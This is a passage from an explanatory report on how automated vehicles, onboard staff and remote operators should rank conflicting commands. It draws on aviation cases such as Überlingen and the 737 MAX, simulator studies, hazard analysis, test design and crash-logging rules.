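With illustrative values of e = 0.06 and d/H = 0.05, the arbiter's expected harm is 0.11·H. If the top-ranked party is wrong in 10% of conflicts, the ranking does slightly better, at 0.10·H. The arbiter makes fewer mistakes than that party, but the delay and confusion outweigh this advantage. If the top-ranked party is wrong in 20% of conflicts, the ranking's expected harm is 0.20·H, and using the arbiter nearly halves it.

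In practice e depends on p, because an arbiter can either let through a mistake by the top-ranked party or overrule that party when it is right. Suppose it lets through 20% of the mistakes and overrules 4.4% of the correct commands. At p = 0.10, that gives the same e of 0.06. But if the top-ranked party is wrong in only 1% of conflicts, almost all the arbiter's errors come from overruling correct commands, and it loses about 0.096·H, nearly ten times as much as the ranking.

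Delay is more dangerous at higher speeds. If software needs half a second to decide whose command to follow, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, more than half its braking distance. The vehicle could brake while the software decides, but braking by default is itself a fixed rule for the most urgent decision. A vehicle that is standing safely only has to wait half a second longer. Case-by-case arbitration is therefore much easier to justify for deciding whether a stopped vehicle may proceed than for deciding who steers at speed.

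The model leaves out how people react to the rule. A monitor who knows the vehicle will correct mistakes may watch less closely, which raises p. If the arbiter favours strong inputs, people will learn to pull harder, and a hard pull will no longer signal an emergency. The model also uses a single value of H, although wrongly stopping often does less harm than wrongly going. And it treats p as known, although nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate it.

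### Two crews with opposite rankings

Aviation has decades of experience with conflicts between a crew, an automatic system and a person on the ground. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructs what happened.

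Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Each crew then gets a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The times below are in UTC.

- **21:34:49:** The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend.
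- **21:34:56:** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys. In the Tupolev, the copilot objects that the system says "climb", and the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down.
- **21:35:03:** The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
- **21:35:13:** The controller reports the other aircraft at two o'clock, on the Tupolev's right. It is coming from the left.
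- **21:35:24:** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster.
- **21:35:32:** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die.

The controller was working alone at two radar screens ten feet apart and was busy with a late arrival. Maintenance had shut down the visual collision warning. It had also shut down the main telephone system, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through. The Tupolev's crew knew none of this. They had 36 seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions and no way to find out which source was unreliable that night.

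Each crew followed a fixed ranking. The Tupolev's flight manual put the controller first, while DHL's procedures put TCAS first. The BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, considered this difference a major factor in the collision.

Either ranking, TCAS first or controller first, would probably have prevented this collision if both crews had used it. If the Boeing's crew had also put the controller first, they would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The accident is therefore strong evidence that everyone needs the same ranking, but on its own it does little to show that TCAS should come first.

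The BFU argued for that separately, on the grounds that an advisory appears only when other protections, such as the controller's instructions, have failed or are not working well enough. In the model, p is therefore much higher when TCAS has issued an advisory, even if the controller is rarely wrong overall. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft, which a controller who has lost track of one of them cannot do.

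Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give advisories priority over controllers. ICAO has since adopted that order, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The BFU accepted that a crew that follows every advisory may have to depart from the controller's instructions and from general right-of-way rules until the conflict is over, FlightGlobal reported.

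Seventeen months before Überlingen, a similar conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS nearly caused a collision in Japan. A controller who had confused two flight numbers told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, while a DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The crews could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10. Nine people on the 747 were seriously injured, but everyone survived. Ranking the controller above TCAS had created the danger, and the pilots' judgement prevented a collision only because they saw the other aircraft in time.

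### How often pilots follow the rule

Two decades after Überlingen, many crews still weren't following the advisories correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from a year of radar data covering the busiest part of European airspace. They did the study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

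| Method | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the aircraft's climb or descent rate with the required rate | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Also allows for reaction time and limited acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The first method is slightly too strict at eight seconds, because a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates as expected needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate. Under the second method, a further 31.4% of crews were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too weakly. For advisories to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 33% under either method.

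OPSGROUP, an aviation network, reported from Eurocontrol's work that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That figure needs caution, because Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that their first method overcounts such responses. Their second method puts the rate at around 5% for climb and descend advisories.

*TCAS RA Not Followed*, a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, gives one reason why crews depart from the rule, which the radar study didn't examine. Pilots had not followed 15% of advisories, and the main reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft. These pilots replaced a fixed ranking with their own judgement. Sometimes they were presumably right, but the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

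Lack of practice may be another reason. Eurocontrol's data contained 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years. Airbus now offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help the crew fly the advisory, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

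### Sidesticks that add, and automation that comes back

The two pilots of a modern Airbus each have a sidestick. On most of these aircraft the sticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the inputs, up to the limit of one full stick movement, so half back and half forward cancel out. A voice announces "dual input", and either pilot can hold down a button that cuts out the other stick. If both use the button, the last to press it has control.

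Before Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 crashed in 2014, one pilot pulled back while the other pushed forward, so their inputs at least partly cancelled out. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the left-seat pilot took priority, and the right-seat pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. Both crews had other serious problems, and neither crash shows what a different rule would have achieved. But a last-press rule only works if the two people agree on who is flying. An employee on a shuttle and a remote driver who have never met are less likely to agree than two pilots who trained for it.

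On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be approaching a stall. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

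Formally, the pilots had priority over MCAS. Switches on their control columns could stop it, and two others could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. But if the false reading continued, MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot released a column switch. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. When an override expires while the fault remains, the outcome depends on how long people can keep repeating the override before they tire.

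Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the column. None of these changes needs an arbiter to decide case by case who has control. An arbiter relying on the same single sensor as the original MCAS might well have given MCAS priority over the pilots, because a steady false reading can look like good evidence.

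SAFe-Copilot has a similar weakness in how it decides when to ask the driver for help. Its uncertainty score rises the more the planner's possible paths differ from one another and change between frames. But a planner that misses a motorcyclist in every frame can produce very consistent paths, and so get a low score.

### What carries over to roads

Vehicles with remote operators also need a shared ranking, because different companies may train the monitors, run the control centre and build the vehicle. If the monitors' manual puts the remote driver first and the remote drivers' manual puts the monitor first, each may wait for the other to brake. If each manual gives priority to its own readers, both would steer, as the two Airbus pilots did.

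The 737 MAX case suggests that automation should keep priority only while independent evidence supports its actions, and that a human override should last until someone deliberately ends it. If a car steers towards a barrier because of a bad lane marking and the driver corrects it, the car should not steer that way again a second after the driver relaxes.

Road conflicts leave even less time for discussion than the one above Überlingen, which strengthens the case for a fixed ranking while the vehicle is moving. At high altitude, TCAS issues an advisory about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and its design allows the crew five seconds to react. A car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in five seconds.

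Unlike an aircraft in flight, a vehicle can stop, and there may then be plenty of time to judge. TCAS units coordinate with each other, but a vehicle cannot coordinate that way with a pedestrian. A vehicle can also enforce its ranking in software, whereas TCAS mostly relies on a pilot to obey. That removes one source of non-compliance, but people on board can still brace against the wheel or freeze. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) warn that simulations which treat every encounter alike can underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. A calculation that gives every safety monitor the same reaction time has the same flaw.

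### Experiments with drivers

The most relevant recent experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), compared a driver-first rule with shared steering. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 24 people aged 23 to 36 had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way road. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated trials, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider.

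In four of those trials, any driver torque above 0.2 newton-metres on the wheel cut the automation's steering to zero. The automation's steering began to return once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. In the other four, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel throughout.

| Measure | Shared steering compared with switching |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter, by 1.33 standard deviations |
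| Minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Conflict between the two torques | No clear difference |

Shared steering was safer in this test, but part of the faster reaction may be passive. George and colleagues timed the reaction under shared steering from the moment the driver's torque opposed the automation's, and hands that merely hold the wheel steady can produce such a torque. The longer time to collision is better evidence because it measures how close the driver came to a collision. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and don't generalise from such a small group of similar participants.

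The switching rule was also a poor example of its kind. Its threshold was about a fiftieth of the 9.5 newton-metres that Regulation 171 permits on a typical wheel, and some drivers complained that control changed abruptly. A rule that returned control only when the driver asked for it might have done better.

More importantly, the automation was always wrong in the staged failures, so the driver-first rule gave priority to the right party whenever the driver intervened. In the model's terms, p was zero, so the experiment could not measure the harm the rule does when the driver is wrong. That would have required trials in which a startled driver swerves for no reason.

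Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may make drivers feel more in control than an early, small one. Whatever the reason, designers can't identify the safer rule by asking drivers which one gives them more control.

Some evidence favours giving the automation more control than the driver. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) simulated cars following one another using cooperative cruise control, in which the cars exchange data by radio. When the vehicle in front braked hard, the cars kept a safe gap only if the driver's share of control was below 0.4, and they crashed when the driver had most of the control. The paper recommends keeping the driver's share below 0.4 at that following distance, because a person needs more time to react. A driver with less than half the control can't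 overrule the automation, which would be hard to reconcile with the German right to override. A designer could avoid the conflict by making the car open a longer gap before it offers the driver control.

The tests of SAFe-Copilot are encouraging but limited. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 simulated scenarios, specifying the driver's plan in each and labelling it correct or incorrect. Survey participants agreed with the arbiter's choice in 92% of cases. If the other 8% were all errors, the arbiter would need p to exceed 8% even if it decided instantly. But o3, the OpenAI model behind the arbiter, can take several seconds to reason before it answers, which is far too long in an emergency. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they would also have to be much faster.

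The arbiter also reduced collisions on a standard driving benchmark, compared with automation alone. In that test, however, the system requested human input when it was uncertain, which is closer to remote assistance than to two parties intervening at once.

Schimpe and colleagues used a simulation of remote driving to compare override of speed alone with override of both speed and steering. They used a path-following program in place of the operator, so the comparison can't show how a person would have reacted to the steering corrections.

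The volunteers in these studies are not typical drivers either. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which used shared steering to teach racing skills, recruited 48 people with an average age of 23, most of whom had already driven a race car or kart. Neither simulator study included older drivers, who make far more pedal errors.

None of these experiments put a person on board, an ADS and a remote operator in conflict at the same time, and results for pairs can't simply be combined to predict how all three would interact. Shared steering helped drivers in Delft who could feel the automation through the wheel, but a third torque, arriving 0.2 seconds late from a control centre, could make it harder for a driver to feel what the automation is doing.

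### A ranking with a few exceptions

Aviation's rule has exceptions. According to OPSGROUP, ICAO requires crews to follow an advisory unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. Airliners have separate warnings for both, so crews can recognise these exceptions quickly. US crews may also decline an advisory when they have definitely seen the other aircraft. That exception depends on the crew's judgement, and an exception this vague can replace much of the rule. In the pilots' survey, sightings were the main reason for not following advisories.

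A good exception picks out a group of conflicts in which the top-ranked party is usually wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this party is wrong in 82% of one recognisable tenth of conflicts and in 2% of the rest. Overall it is wrong in 10%, so a plain ranking loses 0.10·H. If the vehicle reverses the ranking for that tenth, the loss falls to:

(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18)·H = 0.036·H

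Even if the vehicle detects only half of those conflicts, the loss is 0.068·H, well below the arbiter's 0.11·H in the earlier example. The exception keeps the loss low because the designer has made the judgement in advance, and the vehicle only has to check whether a condition holds.

For a road vehicle, four exceptions seem worth having. Each needs a trigger that the vehicle can check and a clear end.

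| Normal rule | Exception | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest braking request wins | The vehicle clears a level crossing first | The map places it on the tracks and the exit is free | The whole vehicle is off the tracks |
| The person at the wheel has priority in steering | The vehicle blocks a swerve into another road user | Two types of sensor detect someone in the new path | The path is clear |
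| The driver's accelerator command takes effect | The vehicle holds back the power | It is stationary or creeping, the pedal is fully down and an obstacle is close | The driver releases the pedal or uses a separate override |
| Emergency braking outranks the remote driver | The remote driver may creep past a false detection | The operator has marked the object, and the sensors don't classify it as a person | The operator releases the button, or a new object appears |

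More than one exception can also apply at once. Four exceptions give 16 combinations of active and inactive, 11 of which have more than one active. Some of these can't occur in practice, but the others need a rule for which exception takes priority. If a driver on a level crossing presses the accelerator all the way down to get past a lowered barrier, the third exception would hold the car on the tracks and the first would let it leave. The first should take priority. Ten exceptions would give 1,024 combinations, and the list would be hard to distinguish from case-by-case arbitration that had never been designed as a whole.

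This is a reason to be strict about adding exceptions. After every serious accident, somebody will propose an exception that would have prevented it, but one accident can't establish that the top-ranked party is usually wrong in conflicts of that kind.

The method that Zhao and colleagues developed in effect ranks the driver first, except when the vehicle is close to an unavoidable collision. The boundary of that exception shifts with the vehicle's speed and the shape of the obstacle. An engineer can define it precisely, but a driver can't memorise it as they could a simple rule, such as that the car will refuse to swerve into someone. The method may therefore suit drivers who need rescuing better than trained monitors, who need to know in advance what their steering will do.

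When the vehicle can't establish whether an exception applies, the ranking should stand. When the employee pulls the wheel towards the cyclist, the shuttle blocks the swerve if two of its own sensors detect the cyclist. If the cyclist appears only on the remote driver's screen, the employee's steering still takes priority. The remote driver can brake, because the shuttle applies the hardest braking request whoever makes it, but the command may arrive too late.

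## Testing the rules and recording who was in command

A ranking with four exceptions has to work even when a message arrives late, a sensor fails or two people each assume that the other has checked the road. Designers can find many of these cases on paper before they build anything. They need tests to find others, and a log to explain the conflicts that still happen in traffic.

### Four ways a release can go wrong

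System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) describes its four steps. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what, and with what feedback. They then identify when each command would be dangerous, and finally look for the causes.

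Take the command with which a remote operator releases a stopped vehicle to proceed. In the state diagram by Wolf and colleagues, this is separate from switching on the ADS. Once the operator activates the ADS, it calculates a starting trajectory but stays where it is until the operator gives the go-ahead. For the shuttle behind the parked van, the analysis could begin like this:

| Type of error | Example | Requirement for the design |
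|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | A pedestrian is behind the van, outside the camera's view | The vehicle checks the road as it moves off, and the employee on board can refuse |
| Not given when needed | The shuttle is blocking an ambulance, but the operator expects the employee to drive | An unanswered request goes to another operator after a fixed time |
| Given too late | The operator approved an empty road, but the message arrives after the pedestrian has set off | The release carries the time stamp of the operator's picture and expires |
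| Applied too long | The shuttle stops again for a new reason, and the old release is still valid | Every new stop cancels the release |

According to *Unsafe Communication*, the last type applies only to continuous commands, such as pressing a pedal. When an operator clicks "go", it is safer to treat the permission as the command, because the permission lasts until something ends it. The click itself has no duration, so an analyst who treated it as the command could leave that row out.

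Permission can also end too soon. If it expires when the shuttle is halfway across the opposite lane, the shuttle might stop in front of oncoming traffic. The time limit should apply to starting the manoeuvre, not to finishing it.

*When Stopping Fails* calls for a formal way of expressing remote guidance, so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. The instruction "go" could mean "go now" or "go when the road is clear", so a release should specify both the manoeuvre and its conditions.

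Analyzing commands one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the employee is holding the brake and the operator releases the shuttle, expecting the employee to keep braking until the road is clear. The employee sees the release on the display, assumes the operator has checked the road, and lifts their foot. Neither has checked the road, though each action would have been safe if the other person had.

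Two extensions of STPA address this problem. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) uses the unsafe commands identified in an ordinary STPA to find conflicts between controllers. When applied to three driver assistance systems, the method found conflicts that would have prevented the systems from working together on the road.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents a method for analysing combinations of commands directly. The method is used to identify gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The employee and operator who rely on each other are an example of a gap. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The method is therefore promising for vehicles with three parties,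 though the case study did not include a road vehicle.

### What published analyses found

Hoffmann and Diermeyer analysed a system in which a remote driver uses a steering wheel and pedals. They identified 17 unsafe cases for the brake command. One of these, failing to brake for an object ahead, had 27 possible causes, including dirt on the camera, poor training and messages arriving out of order. Another was braking too hard with a vehicle close behind. A rule that the hardest braking request wins lets any of three parties make that mistake. However, the analysis could not reveal conflicts between commands, because the remote driver was the only person in control and the system had no ADS.

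*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) has a similar gap. It applies STPA to a Level 4 vehicle and identifies teleoperation as an important source of unsafe commands, but it leaves human control errors aside and concentrates on conditions around the vehicle.

Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which maps the activities in a system and how they depend on each other to show where small variations could combine to cause an accident. They built their map from 77 publications and interviews with seven experts. Five activities had the most connections: driving the vehicle, providing the remote connection, operating remotely, monitoring remotely, and informing the vehicle. Informing the vehicle includes signalling that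 a problem is solved and the vehicle can proceed, and its many connections are a good reason to analyse this release command early.

Grabbe and colleagues also simulated the operator's workload in 16 combinations of fleet size, request rate and staffing. Only three kept the workload manageable for an hour, and two of those divided the work between a dispatcher and a remote operator. Dividing the work reduces overload but adds another person who may give conflicting instructions. The simulation could not show such conflicts, because its operators made no errors and its vehicles stood still until the operator had finished.

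The finding closest to the problem comes from *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, which applies STPA to remote drivers, dispatchers and vehicle automation. It identifies "poorly synchronized and misaligned control" as one of several problems. An example would be a dispatcher rerouting a vehicle while a remote driver is steering it along the old route.

Messages that transfer control need their own analysis. In an example from the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a remote operator requests control of a machine from its fleet control system. Losing the request doesn't directly cause a hazard, but sending it unintentionally can. On the shuttle, an accidental request could take the steering away from someone who is using it.

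In a thesis on the safety of automated driving, Monkhouse sees a need to re-examine controllability when humans and machines share control. In car safety analysis, controllability means how easily the people involved can prevent harm after a fault. When a vehicle has both an employee and a remote driver, controllability depends on whose controls work at that moment, so analysts should assess each control arrangement separately.

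### Building the test matrix

A hazard analysis identifies situations that deserve attention, but testers also need a way to look for conflicts nobody thought of. If each of the three parties has five possible inputs (none, brake, accelerate, steer left and steer right), there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Nobody acts in one of these and only one party acts in 12, so 112 involve at least two parties. Testing each of the 112 in four speed bands and three link states (good, late and lost) requires 112 × 4 × 3 = 1,344 tests.

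The order of arrival matters because a brake command followed by an accelerator command may have a different result from the reverse. Two commands can arrive in two orders and three in six, not counting ties. Counting these orders raises the total to 5,760.

Computers can run all of these. At ten seconds of driving each, 5,760 tests take 16 hours of simulated time. On a test track, at 15 minutes each, they would take 180 eight-hour days. Testers should therefore run the full set in simulation and reduce it only for the track. Starting from the 1,344 tests, they can make two simple reductions:

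- **Lost link.** A remote operator can't send a new command over a lost link, so only conflicts between the other two parties remain. This leaves 960 tests. Commands that get stuck in the network and arrive later need separate tests.
- **Mirror images.** If the software treats left and right alike, one test can cover both. This leaves 568. The reduction is valid for the arbiter but not for the road, where there may be a kerb on one side and oncoming traffic on the other.

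The five inputs don't cover braking and steering at once, which a frightened driver may well do. If the tests include every combination of pedal and steering inputs, each party has nine options, and at least two parties intervene in 704 of the resulting combinations. If steering and speed have separate rankings, testers can try 20 combinations for each, or 40 in total. They still need some tests that combine steering and speed inputs near the limit of tyre grip.

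Kopeikin's method keeps the number of combinations manageable by analysing them in a more abstract form. With any method, testers should not drop a combination just because it seems unlikely, since ordinary driving will not reveal a rare three-way conflict.

A matrix with one test per cell shows whether the rule works in each cell, but not how often it will fail in traffic. To estimate the failure rate, testers need conflicts chosen at random from realistic conditions. If 3,000 of them produce no failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the rule fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conflicts under those conditions.

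Some tests also need real people, because a scripted operator never hesitates or misunderstands the display. For decisions such as choosing between two trajectories, Grabbe and colleagues use error probabilities between 1% and 30%, from an older handbook on human reliability. At 1%, a study with 50 decisions would produce an average of only 0.5 errors, so researchers have to stage wrong approvals to see whether the vehicle and the person on board stop them.

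### What formal checking can prove

A control state machine lists the states of the system and the events that move it from one state to another. Suppose the steering and the accelerator can each be controlled by the monitor, the remote driver or the vehicle. The link has three states, and the vehicle is moving or stopped. A passenger may have pressed "stop now", and a first responder may have set a hold. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 states. A program called a model checker can explore every state the system can reach and every event that could follow.

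A model checker can prove, for example, that the vehicle can never move off during a first responder's hold, or be moving while both the steering wheel and the remote steering are switched off. If a rule fails, the checker produces a sequence of events that leads to the failure. It would find the endless cycle of stops and restarts that German law does not rule out. If the model includes timers, including the hold times that prevent rapid switching, the checker can also prove a maximum time for resolving a conflict.

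The proof applies only to the model. Wolf and colleagues' diagram has no transition for a passenger or safety monitor who intervenes during a trip, so proving it free of errors would not cover those conflicts. A model checker also cannot establish that a camera will detect a pedestrian or that an employee will understand a warning. Model checking is still the easiest way to find contradictions in a ranking, and designers should use it before they write the vehicle's software.

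### When a rule is good enough to deploy

The criteria below are strict enough to reject a bad design, though the time limits are only starting points.

| Criterion | How to test it | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| One identifiable party is in command of each control | Run the full matrix and read the arbiter's output | The output doesn't identify whose command took effect |
| The arbiter resolves every conflict within a fixed time | Measure from the arrival of the second command to the new output | It ever takes longer than 0.1 seconds |
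| Authority never changes unannounced | Stop the test and ask each person who is steering and braking | Someone gives the wrong answer half a second after the change |
| An arbiter failure has a defined result | Shut down the arbiter in the middle of conflicts | The vehicle does anything other than the planned fallback |

The first criterion has to apply to each control separately, because the employee may be steering while the vehicle brakes. Shared control has difficulty meeting this criterion, since a weighted average of two commands may be a command that nobody gave. A designer who wants to use shared control should at least record both commands and the weight given to each.

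An arbiter that runs 20 times a second can meet the 0.1-second limit if it needs no more than two cycles. A vehicle at 50 km/h still travels 1.4 metres in that time.

The system can announce a planned handover beforehand, but in an emergency it has to transfer control first, then immediately give a sound or vibration on board and send a message to the control centre. Asking people who is in command is a better test than checking that the message appeared, because they may not have noticed it.

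The last criterion is the hardest to meet. A separate device can track the arbiter's messages and stop the vehicle along a stored path if two in a row are missing, while keeping a monitor's controls active. This detects an arbiter that has crashed, but not one that keeps sending wrong commands on time. The device therefore also needs a simple check, such as whether the vehicle is accelerating when someone has requested braking. Testers should also shut down the arbiter while the vehicle is on a simulated level crossing, because stopping there is the wrong fallback.

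### A log that can reconstruct a conflict

To reconstruct a conflict, investigators need every command the vehicle received, including those it rejected. For each one, the log needs a time stamp, the decision, the reason and what each person's display showed. In the earlier example, in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the remotely driven shuttle, three of the entries would look like this:

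| Received | Command | Remote driver's picture from | Decision | Reason | Message displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | Employee steers left | – | Accepted | Highest rank for steering | To both: employee is steering |
| 1.1 s | Remote driver brakes | 0.9 s | No effect | Vehicle already braking at least as hard | To remote driver: vehicle is braking |
| 5.0 s | Remote driver accelerates | 2.0 s | Discarded | Picture three seconds old | To remote driver: command rejected |

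The third entry, the time of the picture, explains why the remote driver pressed the accelerator with a pedestrian in the road. The driver's screen showed an empty road, but without that entry the driver would appear reckless.

The vehicle can record which messages it sent but not what appeared on a screen in the control centre. The control centre therefore needs its own log of displayed pictures and warnings, which investigators can match to the vehicle's log through the picture time stamps. The log should also identify the software version and the ranking in force, since an update may have changed both.

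The command log takes up little space. If three parties each generate 20 entries a second at 100 bytes per entry, the log grows by about 22 megabytes an hour. Video takes far more space, so a company might keep it only for conflicts. It should keep the command log for every trip, because otherwise nobody could study the conflicts that the rule resolved well.

### What the recording rules require

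UN Regulation 157 requires a car with automated lane keeping to record events such as the system being switched on or off, a request for the driver to take over and the suppression of the driver's input. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control. They don't cover a remote operator, because the regulation is written for cars with a driver inside.

Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further for driverless vehicles. Under section 1g, as adopted in 2021, the keeper must store when the supervisor released manoeuvres, connection data such as latency, external commands to the vehicle, and which party triggered a safety system. The section requires storage when the supervisor intervenes and in conflicts, including near-accidents. This comes fairly close to the log above, but the section does not expressly require a record of the reason for each decision or of the supervisor's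 screen.

In the United States, the main federal source is the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. The form's field for operator type has options that include a consumer, a company's operator in the vehicle, a remote operator, both of these company operators, and none. Investigators can use the field to find crashes that involved remote staff, but they can't learn from "both" who was steering, whether the other person's controls worked or whether the vehicle rejected a command. Tesla's filing on its January 2026 crash into a barricade has this gap. NHTSA could close much of it by adding three fields: who held each control, who else gave a command, and what the arbiter did with that command.

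Even with better fields, crash reports could show that a rule had failed but not how often it had worked.

### What outsiders cannot yet measure

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, even after follow-up questions. According to the office's report, no federal standards govern remote assistance.

Published figures don't provide the missing information. Grabbe and colleagues cite a Waymo figure of one takeover every 17,847 km. The experts they interviewed estimated that an urban shuttle would request remote assistance about four times an hour, or once every 5 km at 20 km/h. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,500, and they probably measure different kinds of event.

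Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on the rate of requests from its fleet. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could handle at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of 3,000 vehicles. The actual rate could be far lower, because agents may spend much of their time waiting.

The senator's office wants the intervention rate because it shows how far the vehicles depend on people. To judge a priority rule, outsiders would also need to know how often two parties gave commands at once, how often the vehicle overruled one of them, and how often it was right to do so. A fleet whose interventions were almost all harmless questions to stationary vehicles could have a higher intervention rate than one that had several cases of conflicting steering commands at high speed.

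Companies with complete logs could count how often commands conflict, but it is harder to work out which command was right, because the rejected one was never carried out. Recorded sensor data can settle some cases, such as when a shuttle brakes for a shadow it mistook for a pedestrian. But if the shuttle blocks a swerve, investigators have to simulate the swerve and guess how other road users would have reacted.
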